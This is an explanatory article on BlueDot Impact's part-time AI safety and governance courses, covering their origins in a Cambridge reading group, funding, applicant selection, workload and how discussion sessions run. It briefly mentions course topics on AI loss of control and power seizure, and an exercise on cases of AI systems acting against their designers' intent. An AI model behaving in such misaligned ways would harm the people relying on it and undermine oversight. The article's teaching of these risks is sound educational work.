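# Part-time cohort courses on AI safety and AI governance for working professionals

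## What part-time AI safety courses are and how they began

Part-time AI safety courses are short, mostly free and mostly online. Working adults read about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence and meet in small groups to discuss the reading. The largest provider is BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit with most of its staff in San Francisco and London. Most of its students begin with a course called AGI Strategy. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work.

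The part-time version of BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* course in December 2026 takes about five hours a week for five weeks. Each week, participants spend three hours reading and writing and two on a Zoom call with about eight others and a facilitator. The course is free and has no fixed class time. Applicants say when they are available, and BlueDot tries to find them a group that fits.

As of September 2026, BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* course runs for five weeks, though BlueDot revises it often. The first week covers the race to build AGI, including what is at stake, what kind of future participants would want, and why competitors find it hard to coordinate. The second week covers what drives AI progress and how it could speed up. The third, called "Pathways to Harm", covers loss of control, authoritarianism and biological misuse. The fourth covers strategies for getting through the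 transition to AGI, with time set aside for objections, and ends with participants writing their own assessment of the situation. In the last week they choose a focus, go deeper into one area and plan what to do next. The reading is mostly essays and articles. In March 2026 the opening part of BlueDot Impact's *Unit 3* took 55 minutes and included "AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined" and a piece on how a small group might use AI to seize power. The final week's plan came with a template, with ten minutes allotted for it in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 5*.

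BlueDot puts the curriculum online, so people can also work through it alone. The course adds group discussions and deadlines. A participant in a sister course on technical safety wrote in *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course* that the discussions made the material stick and that the weekly schedule kept them studying through a busy few weeks, which had rarely happened when they studied at their own pace. In *Completing the BlueDot AGI Strategy Course*, a microbiologist working in Nigeria described starting with a vague idea about genetic sequencing for pandemic preparedness and finishing with a narrower one, a mobile laboratory that would sample rural communities. When a reader asked what someone would miss by studying alone, the microbiologist named the community and its exchange of ideas, but added that the community seemed to favour certain kinds of people and certain places.

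AGI Strategy is a cohort course, meaning that participants start and finish together on fixed dates and take part in live group discussions. Each discussion group has six to nine people and meets weekly with a facilitator, who leads the conversation rather than lecturing. BlueDot calls this group a "cohort", but people also use that word for everyone who starts a course in the same round, so "intake" is a clearer name for the larger set. BlueDot also offers AGI Strategy in an intensive format, with the same 25 hours completed in five days.

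The courses divide their subject into AI alignment and AI governance. AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Fundamentals* quotes Adam Jones of BlueDot, who defines it slightly more narrowly as "making AI systems try to do what their creators intend them to do". AI governance covers the laws, institutions and agreements that shape how people build and use AI. BlueDot Impact runs a 30-hour follow-on course on technical safety and a 25-hour one on governance, and recommends taking AGI Strategy first.

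Other ways into the field take more time, and some of them pay participants. Bootcamps, such as those funded by the grant of about $140,000 in Open Philanthropy's *ML4Good* (2025), take place in person and fill whole days. The research fellowships and residencies in cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) generally pay a stipend or cover costs, and require research or policy work in return. University courses follow the university's timetable. For example, Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2026) meets on Thursdays from 3:45 to 6:30 p.m., and enrolled students must attend in person. A course of five hours a week can run after work. AI Safety Montréal's *AGI Strategy course*, which uses BlueDot's curriculum, meets on five Monday evenings from 23 November to 21 December 2026.

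### From a reading group to a course

In 2020, the only regular activity for people in Cambridge interested in AI safety was a discussion group that met to talk about a paper or blog post members had read. Jamie Bernardi, who ran the group and later co-founded BlueDot Impact, found that many people came but stopped attending because they could not follow the discussion. It was unclear whether they needed to know machine learning, the methods by which computers learn from data. Regular members had to explain the same basic ideas to each newcomer, and attendance stayed low.

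Newcomers had few alternatives. The usual advice was to read everything on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post work on alignment, or to talk to a researcher. Beginners who read the forum had to work out for themselves which posts were important and which were half-baked. Conversations took up researchers' time and favoured people who were confident enough to ask an expert basic questions.

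In November 2020 Dewi Erwan discussed the state of the group with Richard Ngo, then a PhD student at Cambridge. Erwan worked with EA Cambridge, the local branch of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. Ngo offered to put together a structured curriculum that would start with the arguments for worrying about AGI and end with the proposed technical solutions. Bernardi remembers the plan as a modest one, to create an onboarding course for the Cambridge reading group.

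The first round ran from January to March 2021. Ten leaders of local AI safety groups around the world signed up, and Ngo and the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger each took five of them through the material over seven weeks. The round tested the curriculum and trained ten people who could lead groups of their own in later rounds.

Ngo then made large revisions, and in late May 2021 EA Cambridge opened applications online to anyone. Erwan expected about 50. Bernardi later recalled that 230 people applied, while Erwan's own counts are 258 and 268. Erwan thought lockdowns might partly explain the surprise, since people stuck at home were unusually keen on virtual programmes. Bernardi thought demand had built up because effective altruists had spent years telling people that AI safety was a pressing problem while giving them very little to do about it. The two explanations are compatible, but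 they led to different forecasts at the time. Demand that came from lockdowns would have faded afterwards, and it did not.

EA Cambridge accepted 168 participants and found 28 facilitators, most of them outside the United Kingdom. (Ngo put the numbers at around 150 and 25.) The organisers ranked everyone by their knowledge of AI safety, machine learning skill and career stage, then grouped people of similar levels together to avoid the problems caused by mixing beginners and experts in the reading group. From mid-July, groups of about five met on Zoom for an hour and a half a week over seven weeks, with about two hours of reading beforehand. Participants could then spend four weeks on an optional project.

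The organisers replaced the last three weeks with a short governance curriculum for some applicants, who cared more about policy than algorithms. By the third round, planned for January to March 2022, governance had its own track.

By then the course had grown beyond its original purpose and the organisation that hosted it. The team that ran it, which had also run a course on alternative proteins, set up a separate organisation, BlueDot Impact, to work only on courses. Its *Who we are* page dates the founding to August 2022, in Cambridge. (The Canadian company BlueDot, which tracks infectious diseases, is unrelated.) BlueDot Impact moved to London in 2023 and moved its headquarters to San Francisco in 2026.

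BlueDot Impact says that reading groups "evolved into" the courses, but Bernardi, one of its founders, says Erwan and Ngo built the course because the reading group was not working. Bernardi's account helps explain the format, since graded groups, a fixed order of readings and a facilitator who knows the field were all meant to fix particular faults in an open discussion group.

### Two early objections

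Some researchers in the field did not think the course was a good idea, because they believed serious people could already learn the subject from the source materials. They had some reason to think so, since they had learned it that way themselves when there was no other option.

Bernardi agreed with much of this. He thought that people willing to dig through the sources and work the problem out from first principles were plausibly the sort who would become successful researchers. He also accepted that it made little sense to put large numbers of people through a course when they had so few places to go afterwards. But he argued that even the best self-starters lose a lot of time building their own curriculum, and that without a course they may miss the most important ideas. He added that a field eventually needs many people, and that when its main ideas are laid out in one place, outsiders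 can see the gaps and feel entitled to criticise.

The argument from time is the most solid of these, but it also requires the largest concession. If the strongest participants would have entered the field anyway, the course only starts their careers sooner. That is worth something, perhaps a great deal in a field that moves this fast, but it is less than creating those careers. For people who would have given up on the Alignment Forum after a week, the course could determine whether they enter the field at all. In 2021 the founders could only guess how many participants belonged to each group.

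The other objection was that the course might do harm by drawing attention to the idea of AGI, because some of the people it reached might build AGI before anyone knew how to make it safe. Bernardi took this seriously, and still thinks it was reasonable to be cautious about promoting the concept before OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. But he replied that most applicants expressed a genuine interest in working on safety, rather than just in learning what AGI systems could do. He also argued that everyone had heard of AGI after ChatGPT, so a course added little attention by comparison.

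Neither reply settles the matter, and Bernardi did not claim otherwise. He wrote that at some point you have to make someone unhappy to get things done. Applicants to a safety course have an obvious reason to say they care about safety. The point about ChatGPT is strong for any course that runs today, but it cannot justify the decision to go ahead in 2021, when nobody knew that ChatGPT was coming. The objection now also extends to where alumni work. BlueDot's list of alumni employers begins with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, all of which are trying to build very powerful AI. Many of those alumni may well do safety work there, but someone who thinks that talented people speed these companies up whatever their role would still object.

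### BlueDot Impact's money and size

Most of the traceable funding comes from Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker. It supported BlueDot in July 2023 and again in August 2024, when it recommended £3,867,018 (about $5 million) over two years, according to Open Philanthropy's *BlueDot Impact General Support* (2024). In 2025 it recommended $25,649,888 over three years, in a grant listed on the website of the foundation Good Ventures. The 2024 and 2025 grants total about $30.6 million.

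BlueDot Impact had five staff and had raised $34 million since 2022 when it wrote *Startup studio*. By late November 2026, its *About us* listed 20 staff and $71 million raised, with a plan to grow to 50 people within a year. About half of the total therefore seems to be recent, although BlueDot's year-by-year history gives no amount for 2026. BlueDot has used part of the money to award $12.6 million in grants to people who are changing careers or starting projects.

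The number of people trained is harder to pin down. BlueDot's history has 400 participants in 2022 on what it calls its first AI safety course, a count that leaves out the two rounds of 2021, then 900 people trained in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024. If each of those figures covers a single year, the total at the end of 2024 was about 4,800. After that the published totals stop lining up:

| When the figure was online | BlueDot's stated total |
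|---|---|
| April 2026 | over 7,000 trained |
| July 2026 | over 5,000 trained |
| mid-November 2026 | 10,000+ alumni |
| late November 2026 | 10,000+ trained |
| early December 2026 | 10,000+ alumni and 12,000 trained, on the same page |

A running total cannot fall between April and July, so the July figure is almost certainly out of date. The two December figures could both be right if "trained" includes everyone who started a course and "alumni" includes only those who finished, but BlueDot does not define either word there. The totals also include people who took biosecurity courses, so the number who have studied AI safety or AI governance with BlueDot is lower by an unknown amount.

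Even the lowest of the recent totals is large for this field. In *Startup studio*, BlueDot put the number of people working full-time on AI safety at about 2,000, and in November 2026 its home page gave the number working to make AI go well as "only a few thousand people". By BlueDot's own numbers, its courses have taught several times as many people as the field employs, so most of them cannot be working in it full-time.

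## How applicants are recruited and chosen

BlueDot Impact did no marketing at the start of 2023 and relied on word of mouth. Recommendations still brought in 60% of the people it accepted onto its March 2024 AI Alignment course, according to *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (Jones, 2024). Of all accepted participants, 20% came from the effective altruism community and another 15% from 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation that grew out of it.

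BlueDot's acceptance rates varied widely by where applicants heard about the course, although it does not score them on this. It accepted 63% of applicants from LessWrong, a forum with a long history of discussing AI risk, and 58% from 80,000 Hours, but only 14% from LinkedIn ads. Jones suspected that LessWrong readers and 80,000 Hours users already shared BlueDot's view of the problem and had thought about how they might help.

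### Paid advertising in 2024

BlueDot advertised to reach people outside this network. The LinkedIn ads for the March course brought in few participants, a third of whom dropped out, about twice the average rate. None of them submitted a project that BlueDot rated as high-quality.

For the June 2024 alignment course it tried five platforms, including Blind, an anonymous forum popular with tech workers, and DEV Community, a site for programmers. Jones (2024), in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, gave the costs:

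| Platform | Cost per click | Cost per application | Cost per accepted application |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | £1.67 | £75.83 | £227.59 |
| Twitter | £0.20 | £136.82 | £345.30 |
| Reddit | £0.17 | £1,574.55 | none accepted |
| Blind | £0.58 | £804.89 | none accepted |
| DEV Community | £9.73 | no applications | none accepted |

A click on a Reddit ad cost about a tenth as much as one on LinkedIn, but an application from Reddit cost about twenty times as much. BlueDot Impact could have predicted the result of its ads on DEV. Its staff calculated afterwards, in *3 lessons we learned from launching ads on DEV*, that a $1,000 campaign there should have yielded about one application.

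BlueDot Impact considered LinkedIn applicants slightly better than other applicants and reported a higher acceptance rate for them. However, the costs in the table imply that it accepted about a third of LinkedIn applicants and about 40% of Twitter applicants. These rates may be based on few people, and staff sometimes counted an applicant as only partly due to an ad, for instance when the person had also heard about the course from a friend.

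BlueDot Impact estimated that it spent roughly £440 per student on its 2022 alignment course. Even through LinkedIn, finding one accepted applicant in 2024 cost about half that, which is expensive for a free course.

Jones thought the wording of BlueDot Impact's June ads was fairly weak. Staff had worked more on the images and had not tested any changes to the wording. Ads with technical references brought some of BlueDot's cheapest LinkedIn clicks, at $1.31 to $1.49 each, compared with $2.14 for the best ad from the March course. In a test, a bright purple "Apply now" banner made clicks 14% cheaper.

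BlueDot Impact received more than 1,100 applications for its August 2024 governance course, and about 15% of the people it accepted came through paid marketing. On LinkedIn, an ad promising a certificate produced the cheapest clicks, but the applicants it brought in had one of the lowest acceptance rates. Ads in the political news outlet Politico did surprisingly badly, which staff blamed on cluttered designs and text too small to read.

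Reaching professionals outside the field was still hard in 2026. A community organiser in San Francisco wrote a LinkedIn post about AI safety for these professionals, and BlueDot gave a small grant to promote it as an ad. The post had 118,000 impressions in twelve days and led to 27 calls, but *Learnings from a viral LinkedIn post* reports only three resulting applicants to BlueDot.

### How selection tightened

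In 2022, BlueDot Impact received 450 applications for its alignment course and made 342 offers (76%). Two staff members spent two weeks evaluating the applications. BlueDot later automated most of that work, using set criteria.

By the March 2024 course, reviewers were rating each application on a five-step scale from "strong no" to "strong yes". They usually accepted both kinds of yes and some of the neutral applications. The number of facilitators BlueDot could find limited the number of places.

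BlueDot Impact rejected more than half of applications to AGI Strategy, Li-Lian Ang of BlueDot wrote in *Is the AGI strategy course right for you* in April 2026. Three weeks earlier, her colleague Joshua Landes put the rejection rate for Frontier AI Governance, the follow-on course, at about 75%.

The bar has probably risen, but by less than these rates suggest. They cover different courses, and the pool of applicants has changed since BlueDot relied on word of mouth. Landes wrote that most of the people he turned away were not bad candidates and had simply applied to the wrong course. BlueDot's analyses of two 2024 rounds partly support him. They sorted rejected applications by their main fault:

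| Main fault | Governance course, April 2024 | Alignment course, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Plan too vague | 37% | 54% |
| Misunderstood the course's focus | 32% | 35% |
| Plan too complex or indirect | 17% | under 1% |
| Contradictory goals | 6% | under 1% |

The governance figures come from BlueDot Impact, and the alignment figures from its *Top Mistakes in AI Alignment Course Applications*. After all decisions for the alignment course were final, staff used a language model to classify the applications and checked random samples. Only 5% fell into a category made up mainly of people who seemed to lack relevant skills or impressive achievements. Most unsuccessful applicants were rejected because they could not explain what they would do with the course, or because they wanted a different one.

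### What an application has to show

In 2024 BlueDot mostly wanted a believable plan, but by 2026 it also wanted evidence that the applicant had started on it. Ang counts applying for roles, going to events, building things, writing, and talking to people in the field as evidence. The plan can be imperfect, but it has to be more specific than "apply for fellowships", which BlueDot sees in dozens of applications every round.

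Ang and Landes both suggest that people ask themselves three questions before applying. Are they focused on frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems, or on AI in general? Do they have a specific reason to take the course now? Will they act on it fully within six months? Neither explains what acting "fully" involves, such as whether someone must have changed jobs by then or only started looking.

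BlueDot Impact also uses the application to judge how someone will behave in a discussion group, so a strong CV is not enough. Ang and Landes say BlueDot has rejected many people from prestigious institutions who wrote three-word applications, and accepted sharp people with more modest job titles. By December 2026, BlueDot was telling applicants to its AGI Strategy course, "We don't care about your CV."

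In 2024, BlueDot Impact's *Am I the right fit for BlueDot's courses* discouraged people from applying if they could not commit at least five hours a week.

For the governance course, Landes wanted applicants to have already engaged with frontier AI governance and to name a concrete gap that the course would fill. He described AGI Strategy as "a prerequisite and not as a ticket". He wrote that graduates who had gone on to write or build something in the field should say so, but that those whose main next step was another course might need more time. This makes sense if the aim is to get people into the institutions that govern AI, since enrolling in a second course is weak evidence that someone will try to join one.

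By November 2026, BlueDot Impact's *Frontier AI Governance* had grown to 40 hours and no longer required a previous BlueDot course, though it advised some familiarity with AI's capabilities and risks. BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety* does not require *AGI Strategy* either. The next step on the technical side, BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Project*, gives priority to graduates of *Technical AI Safety*.

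The technical course requires some understanding of how developers train language models. A staff member who reviewed about 1,000 applications for BlueDot Impact found that many rejected applicants did not know enough about this to follow the discussions. Applicants did not need a computer science degree, and successful ones had come from philosophy, policy, biology and business. They could show their understanding by writing an explainer or training a small neural network. Watching videos about AI safety was a start, but it did not show that someone could work with the ideas.

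### Who takes the courses, and who should look elsewhere

In 2024 BlueDot Impact described the most typical participant in its alignment course as a working professional living in a rich English-speaking country, often the United States or the United Kingdom, and usually with several years of experience and a background in computing. It estimated that only 18 of the 342 people it accepted in 2022, or 5%, were already working on AI safety.

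AGI Strategy seems to draw a wider range of people. BlueDot Impact says recent participants have included teachers, community organisers and people from policy, engineering, law, medicine, operations and academia. It does not give the share from each background, so the mix could be even, or most participants could be software engineers.

Jones made a rough comparison, by national income, of strong participants in the March 2024 alignment course with the rest. He counted participants as strong if they had a top-rated application, a high-quality project or a facilitator's recommendation. Of the strong participants whose country BlueDot knew, 94% came from countries with a GDP per person above $20,000, compared with 81% of other participants. Jones thought education, money, free time and internet quality might all contribute to the difference. He decided against using country in admissions,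 partly because it seemed unfair.

BlueDot Impact takes career stage into account. It leans towards professionals, who had the best attendance in March 2024, and Jones planned to start favouring PhD students, who had the highest rate of good projects. In June 2024 BlueDot chose not to advertise to university students, although they were much cheaper to reach, because undergraduates attended less, produced weaker projects and were less likely to later work in the field.

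Many professionals looking for a course in "AI governance" want to learn about internal company rules and legal compliance, which BlueDot does not teach. Landes sends them to the AIGP, a professional certificate in AI governance from the IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, or to training in ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. He describes compliance as real work that BlueDot respects but does not focus on. An AI ethics course is a better fit for people interested mainly in algorithmic bias or fairness. Ang recommends The Future of AI, a two-hour self-paced introduction, to anyone who has not yet thought seriously about the risks of advanced AI.

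BlueDot Impact illustrated the difference with two invented lawyers who both deal with the European Union's AI Act. The first works on regulatory compliance at a bank and wants the bank to follow the law. The second works for Ireland's data protection regulator, which oversees Google, Meta and OpenAI, and will help set its strategy on AI. BlueDot would consider the regulator's lawyer a good fit and the bank's lawyer a poor one. The AIGP is probably a better choice for the bank's lawyer, because that job is to comply with rules other people have written.

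### What selection gains and costs

Choosing people who have already started should improve discussions. Mixing beginners with regulars had held back the Cambridge reading group, and a group of eight has little room for people who have not done the reading.

The evidence that BlueDot can identify these people is weaker. For the March 2024 course, Jones compared participants whose applications had earned a "strong yes" with everyone else BlueDot had accepted. Facilitators named 11% of the "strong yes" group as especially promising, compared with 5% of the others. But similar shares of the two groups produced high-quality projects (14% and 12%) and missed no more than one session (28% and 30%).

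The strongest applicants were often keener, but they were also busier, and some saw no need for a project because they already did similar work in their jobs. Jones thought these effects might be cancelling out. His comparison leaves out everyone BlueDot rejected, so the scores may still have helped screen out people who would have done badly. But when Jones looked up a few rejected applicants, he concluded that BlueDot probably should have accepted them.

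Selection also inflates the career figures. People already applying for AI safety jobs are more likely to have one a year later, whether or not they take the course. If BlueDot admits more of them, the share of graduates working in the field will rise even if the teaching has no effect. Measuring how much of the rise the course caused would require a comparison group, such as rejected applicants.

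Busy professionals who take AI safety seriously but have not had time to work on it are the most likely to miss out on a place. BlueDot Impact made its courses part-time because it expected the most ambitious and skilled people to already have demanding jobs. Those jobs leave them little time for events, side projects and networking before they apply.

How much this matters depends on how much action BlueDot expects from applicants. In 2024, its invented examples of strong applicants had not done very much. An actuary who wanted to move into governance research had talked to a few friends in the field and spent an afternoon building a spreadsheet to estimate cybersecurity risks from AI. A product manager at a health technology start-up had spoken to a recruiter about a job at the AI Safety Institute. Most people with full-time jobs could do that much in a weekend if they knew it would count.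 It is less clear whether it would still be enough in 2026.

The six-month test may be harder to pass, especially for people who need a year or more to leave a job or retrain. BlueDot Impact's advice to undecided people is also mixed. In April 2026 Ang asked for something more specific than a general wish to apply for fellowships, but by December BlueDot was telling people who did not know which direction to take that the course was meant to help them find one. It also encouraged people to apply even if they were unsure whether they fit.

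Rejected applicants can still study the curriculum on their own. But as Ang explains, people apply mainly to join BlueDot's community, and BlueDot supports its members with one-to-one advice and grants for changing careers. A professional who has not yet started to change careers may need that help more than someone already applying for jobs.

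## How the courses fit around a full-time job

The AGI Strategy course takes five hours a week. Participants can do the three hours of reading and writing at almost any time, but the two-hour call is harder to schedule because about eight other people have to be free at the same time.

The follow-on courses take longer. BlueDot Impact asks for two to three hours of preparation and a two-hour call each week in its six-week technical course. The enlarged governance course has six calls, and BlueDot asks for four to five hours of preparation before each.

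Earlier courses spread the work over more weeks. In the March 2024 alignment course, participants prepared for two to three hours each week and then met for an hour and 50 minutes, according to BlueDot Impact's *Template Session Plan*. After seven weeks of this, they spent about four more weeks on a project. BlueDot added an eighth taught session in June, according to its *June 2024 alignment course updates*. The project took about 20 additional hours.

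| Course | Hours a week | Weeks | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment, mid-2021 | about 3.5 | 7, then an optional 4-week project | about 25 before the project |
| Alignment, June 2024 | 4–5 | 8, then about 4 on a project | about 50–60 with the project |
| AGI Strategy, 2026 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Technical AI Safety, 2026 | about 5 | 6 | 30 |
| Frontier AI Governance, late 2026 | 6–7 | 6 | about 40 |

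Apart from the new governance course, the courses have changed more in length than in weekly workload. Someone with a job can probably commit to five weeks more reliably than to twelve. However, BlueDot has partly divided the old course into pieces. Someone who takes AGI Strategy, the technical course and the 30-hour technical project that follows it will spend 85 hours, well above the 2024 total. But they can stop after any of the three and still have completed a full course or project.

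### Finding a time to meet

BlueDot Impact sets the timetable after it has chosen the participants. Each participant marks the hours when they are free, and software looks for a slot that also suits five to seven other people with similar knowledge and a facilitator who knows more than they do. BlueDot's *How flexible is my time commitment on BlueDot courses* describes the process, and BlueDot has published the code for the grouping tool.

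The scheduling software cannot place someone who has only an hour free at a time. *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (Jones, 2024) reports that several participants in the March 2024 alignment course listed free periods too short for the call, so BlueDot changed the form to require longer blocks. People who had very few free hours or answered late were also hard to place. Still, 93% of those who had confirmed a place attended their first meeting. Of those who missed it, one had lost their internet connection in a storm and another was on a flight delayed by several hours.

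After that, participants can switch groups for a single week or permanently. Course weeks at BlueDot Impact run from Sunday to Saturday, so a person who misses a Wednesday call can usually attend the same session with another group by Saturday. Large courses have up to 30 groups, and small ones have about ten.

Jones counted 1,052 requests to switch groups in the March 2024 course. Staff had to handle 15% of them by hand, usually because none of the available sessions suited the participant. They often had to choose between overfilling a group and putting someone in with people at a very different level. The number of manual requests fell quite a bit when BlueDot began asking for a reason with each one. Jones accepted that some people might now be missing the session instead, but thought the change was probably worth it.

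Switching groups also affects the people who stay in theirs. Jones (2024) reports in *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* that one participant in that course had only two or three regulars in their group and would have liked four to six. In BlueDot Impact's *Alignment participant user interviews*, conducted during the June 2024 course, some people who switched enjoyed their new groups and liked getting straight to business, while others felt less connected and were slower to offer an answer. Jones thought BlueDot had the balance between flexibility and stable groups about right.

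Automation makes it practical to offer this much choice. In 2022, the logistics of one course took a staff member three months of full-time work. BlueDot Impact later said logistics took about a fifth of a full-time post, after software had taken over onboarding emails, availability forms, grouping and most switches.

Software faults also wasted participants' time. In March 2024, BlueDot set up an automatic rule to remove anyone who missed two sessions in a row, but a bug caused emails to be sent to some people who had done nothing wrong. Jones found that 16% of responses to the end-of-course survey included complaints about the course website. Some people lost all their work on a written exercise when they pressed "submit". BlueDot told participants to keep copies elsewhere, and after the June course it believed it had fixed the problem.

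### A working week, and where it breaks

A nine-to-five office worker in London might be on the second unit of AGI Strategy, with a group that meets on Wednesdays from seven to nine in the evening. In early 2026, BlueDot Impact's *Start Contributing* listed that unit's three parts at 30, 65 and 80 minutes, or just under three hours in total.

She does the 80-minute part on Sunday morning. On Monday she reads the shortest part on her phone on the train, and on Tuesday evening she does the rest. On Wednesday she gets home, eats quickly and opens her laptop just before seven. She then has no coursework until the weekend. These days are full, but most people could manage this for five weeks. The second unit is also one of the heavier ones, while the first and fourth came to about two and a quarter hours each.

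The plan depends on the reading taking as long as BlueDot expects. A participant in the alignment course wrote in *Blue Dot AI Alignment Course* (2024) that the reading took "a lot longer" than the advertised two to three hours, because they often needed more background and the optional readings added more time. After the June 2024 course, BlueDot Impact acknowledged that it had often underestimated how long technical readings take, and noted that no single estimate suits everyone because reading speed and prior knowledge vary.

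Jones reported that only 3% of responses to BlueDot's survey after the March 2024 course included complaints about the intensity of the content or the reading estimates. BlueDot also sent the survey to people who had dropped out, but those with the least time for the course were probably also the least likely to complete it.

Some participants choose to do more. One person who replied to Clifford's *Thread*, a forum discussion of an earlier version of the course, usually prepared for two to three hours but sometimes for five. This participant spent the extra hours on related writing and looking for weak points in the readings, and felt that they were as useful as the first ones. If the London office worker did the same, her weekly total would rise from five hours to seven.

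Nearly everyone BlueDot Impact interviewed in 2024 was already very busy. They prepared at regular times or whenever they could, and finished the readings anywhere from days ahead to just before the call. Some listened to the readings while exercising, or began with whichever looked shortest. Most saved time by asking a chatbot to explain difficult papers in simpler language, but the chatbots of 2024 sometimes made things up, and participants only found out during the session. One person had agreed with their manager to spend a working day each week on the course as professional development. This almost completely solves the problem of finding time, but few employers are likely to offer it.

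Work still got in the way. One interviewee found it very useful to send the facilitator questions before each session, but stopped as pressure at work increased, and regretted it. *Fitting study in around work* (2024) describes independent study of AI safety that took "a back seat" after its writer started a new job. It reports that the most reliable method of study was listening to podcasts and videos on the commute.

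Participants can listen to course material on a commute, but the call takes two hours and needs a quiet room and a steady connection. That is hard to arrange while travelling, and some of the people BlueDot interviewed travelled between time zones for work. Parents and carers can split the reading into the 20-minute blocks that BlueDot suggests, but they cannot split the call, which may well fall at a child's bedtime. Civil servants may also have trouble with the software, since BlueDot holds its calls on Zoom and one participant asked for Microsoft Teams because government computers supported it better.

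BlueDot invited several people who had dropped out, but none replied, so these interviews cover only people who managed to keep up with the course. They are good evidence of how busy people do that, but not of how many found it impossible.

The interviewees kept going largely out of a sense of obligation. Almost all of them did the required reading every week, and they often said this was because they felt committed to their group or to BlueDot's staff, who had visibly put a lot of work into the course. Most said that learning in a group motivated them to continue.

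### What happens during the call

BlueDot's 2024 session plans set a time in minutes for almost every activity, and the participants and facilitator worked through the activities in a shared document. Before the taught sessions began, each group held an 80-minute icebreaker, with several six-minute conversations in pairs and a discussion of how the group wanted to run its meetings.

In August 2026, Chris Strahle, who trained as a doctor and leads biosecurity groups for BlueDot Impact, published a detailed account of facilitating. The work starts two days before the call, when Strahle reminds everyone to prepare and asks which part of the exercises each person chose, so that they don't all research the same thing. Participants add notes and questions to the shared document beforehand. Strahle also writes out answers to the exercises, because it is easier to challenge someone's reasoning after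 working through the problem.

In the second session of the March 2024 course, participants began the call by quietly writing down their questions for five minutes and reading each other's for two, then discussed them for eight minutes. Strahle uses the first few minutes in much the same way, then asks whether anyone hasn't managed to prepare, and kindly asks those who haven't to leave and come to another session.

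Strahle used to let these people stay and listen. But this disrupted the discussion, and the same people often turned up unprepared the following week. The new rule is fair to the rest of the group but hard on someone whose deadline ran over on the day of the call. They now have to find another two-hour slot that week as well as time for the reading.

The next activity in the 2024 session was a form of think-pair-share. Participants had five minutes to vote individually on statements such as "Good AIs will protect us from bad AIs". They then spent ten minutes in pairs on separate video calls, working out which beliefs had led them to vote differently. The whole group discussed the results for 15 minutes, and everyone wrote down one thing they had learned.

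Everyone commits to an opinion before the discussion starts, which gives quieter people something to say and a reason to say it. The activity needs disagreement, but Jones thought participants in the early sessions agreed too much, so staff tried different statements over the week.

After a five-minute break, participants taught each other in pairs. Before the session, each had researched a case in which an AI system did something its designers did not intend. One person explained their case for seven minutes without looking at their notes, then they swapped. The listener had to understand the case well enough to describe from memory what the system was supposed to do, what it did, and what kind of misalignment this was. Several listeners then told the full group about the case they had just learned.

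BlueDot Impact banned notes because of the testing effect, the finding that people remember material better if they have to recall it than if they reread it. Teaching a partner was one of the activities that participants in both 2024 alignment courses liked most. It gave them a reason to do the exercise properly and let them research something nobody else in the group had looked at. The one interviewee who disliked it complained that others had not researched their case in much depth, or had picked the same one. Strahle's insistence on preparation makes more sense given this format, because someone who hasn't done the reading can't teach their partner.

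In the first session of the March 2024 course, the group had 45 minutes to decide how to respond to a fictional company that was about to release an AI able to do many remote jobs. In the scenario, they were the only people outside the company who knew, and they had 24 hours to act. Partway through, the facilitator announced that North Korea had stolen the model. Most participants found the exercise engaging, though some doubted that the scenario was realistic.

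During breakouts, Strahle moves between rooms with the microphone muted, first checking that every pair has started and then staying wherever the conversation is interesting. When someone talks for more than a minute or two in the full group, Strahle raises a virtual hand to signal that they have about two sentences left. Strahle explains this rule in the first session, so the signal is less of a surprise.

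Some of the people BlueDot Impact interviewed found paired breakout rooms less useful for very technical material, because neither partner might know the right answer. Jones found that people in small groups wanted more discussion all together, while people in large groups wanted more time in pairs. Facilitators can adjust the plan to suit the topic and the size of the group.

Participants spent the last 15 minutes of a 2024 session writing down what they had learned, anything they intended to do as a result, and feedback for the organisers, and then comparing notes. Strahle also has them divide up the following week's topics before they leave, so each person has told the group what they will prepare.

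### Whether the discussion adds anything to the reading

When BlueDot Impact asked participants what had been most valuable about the March 2024 course, 63% of the responses mentioned the readings and exercises, and half mentioned the group discussions. After the June course, participants said the discussions had helped them understand the material, meet others and keep up with the work.

Jones also compared the course with research on other online courses. In those studies, between 2% and 15% of participants completed eight-week courses, whereas 74% of the March 2024 participants attended the last taught session. The discussion groups may not be the reason for the difference.

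But most of those online courses let anyone enrol with a click, while BlueDot selected its participants from written applications. Attending a final session is also easier than completing a course. Jones also compared BlueDot's figure with attendance at university tutorials, which is usually about 30% to 60%. Tutorials are live discussions in small groups too, so the format alone probably doesn't explain BlueDot's higher figure.

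A proper test would give similar applicants the same readings and put only some of the applicants in groups. BlueDot could do this fairly easily, since its curriculum is already free online and it has more applicants than places. Without such a test, the participants' own accounts are the better evidence. They make it plausible that a weekly appointment with other people helps someone with a job keep studying, but they do not show how much it helps.

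### Who leads the groups

In 2022 BlueDot Impact struggled to find enough good facilitators, which it described as a significant barrier to growth. Staff sent last-minute messages to people they knew, asking whether they were interested or could recommend anyone.

At that time facilitators usually took one or two groups each. In 2024 BlueDot began hiring Teaching Fellows, who lead five to ten groups on part-time or full-time contracts and help improve the curriculum. BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment Teaching Fellow*, an advert for the role, lists 15 to 30 hours of work a week for 16 weeks and pay of £4,900 to £9,600 for each round of the course.

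BlueDot said it made the change because it had seen that people who led more groups tended to run better sessions, give more useful feedback on the curriculum, and be better placed to help participants afterwards. This is plausible, since someone who runs the same session eight times in a week will soon learn which questions don't work. But BlueDot published no measurements with these claims, and it also had a practical motive, because recruiting one leader for ten groups takes much less work than recruiting ten.

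Candidates for the role lead a practice discussion in their 30-minute interview, with the interviewers playing the participants, according to BlueDot Impact's *Teaching Fellow, AI Alignment*. That seems a better test than a conversation about teaching, especially for researchers who know the subject well but have never had to get a silent group talking.

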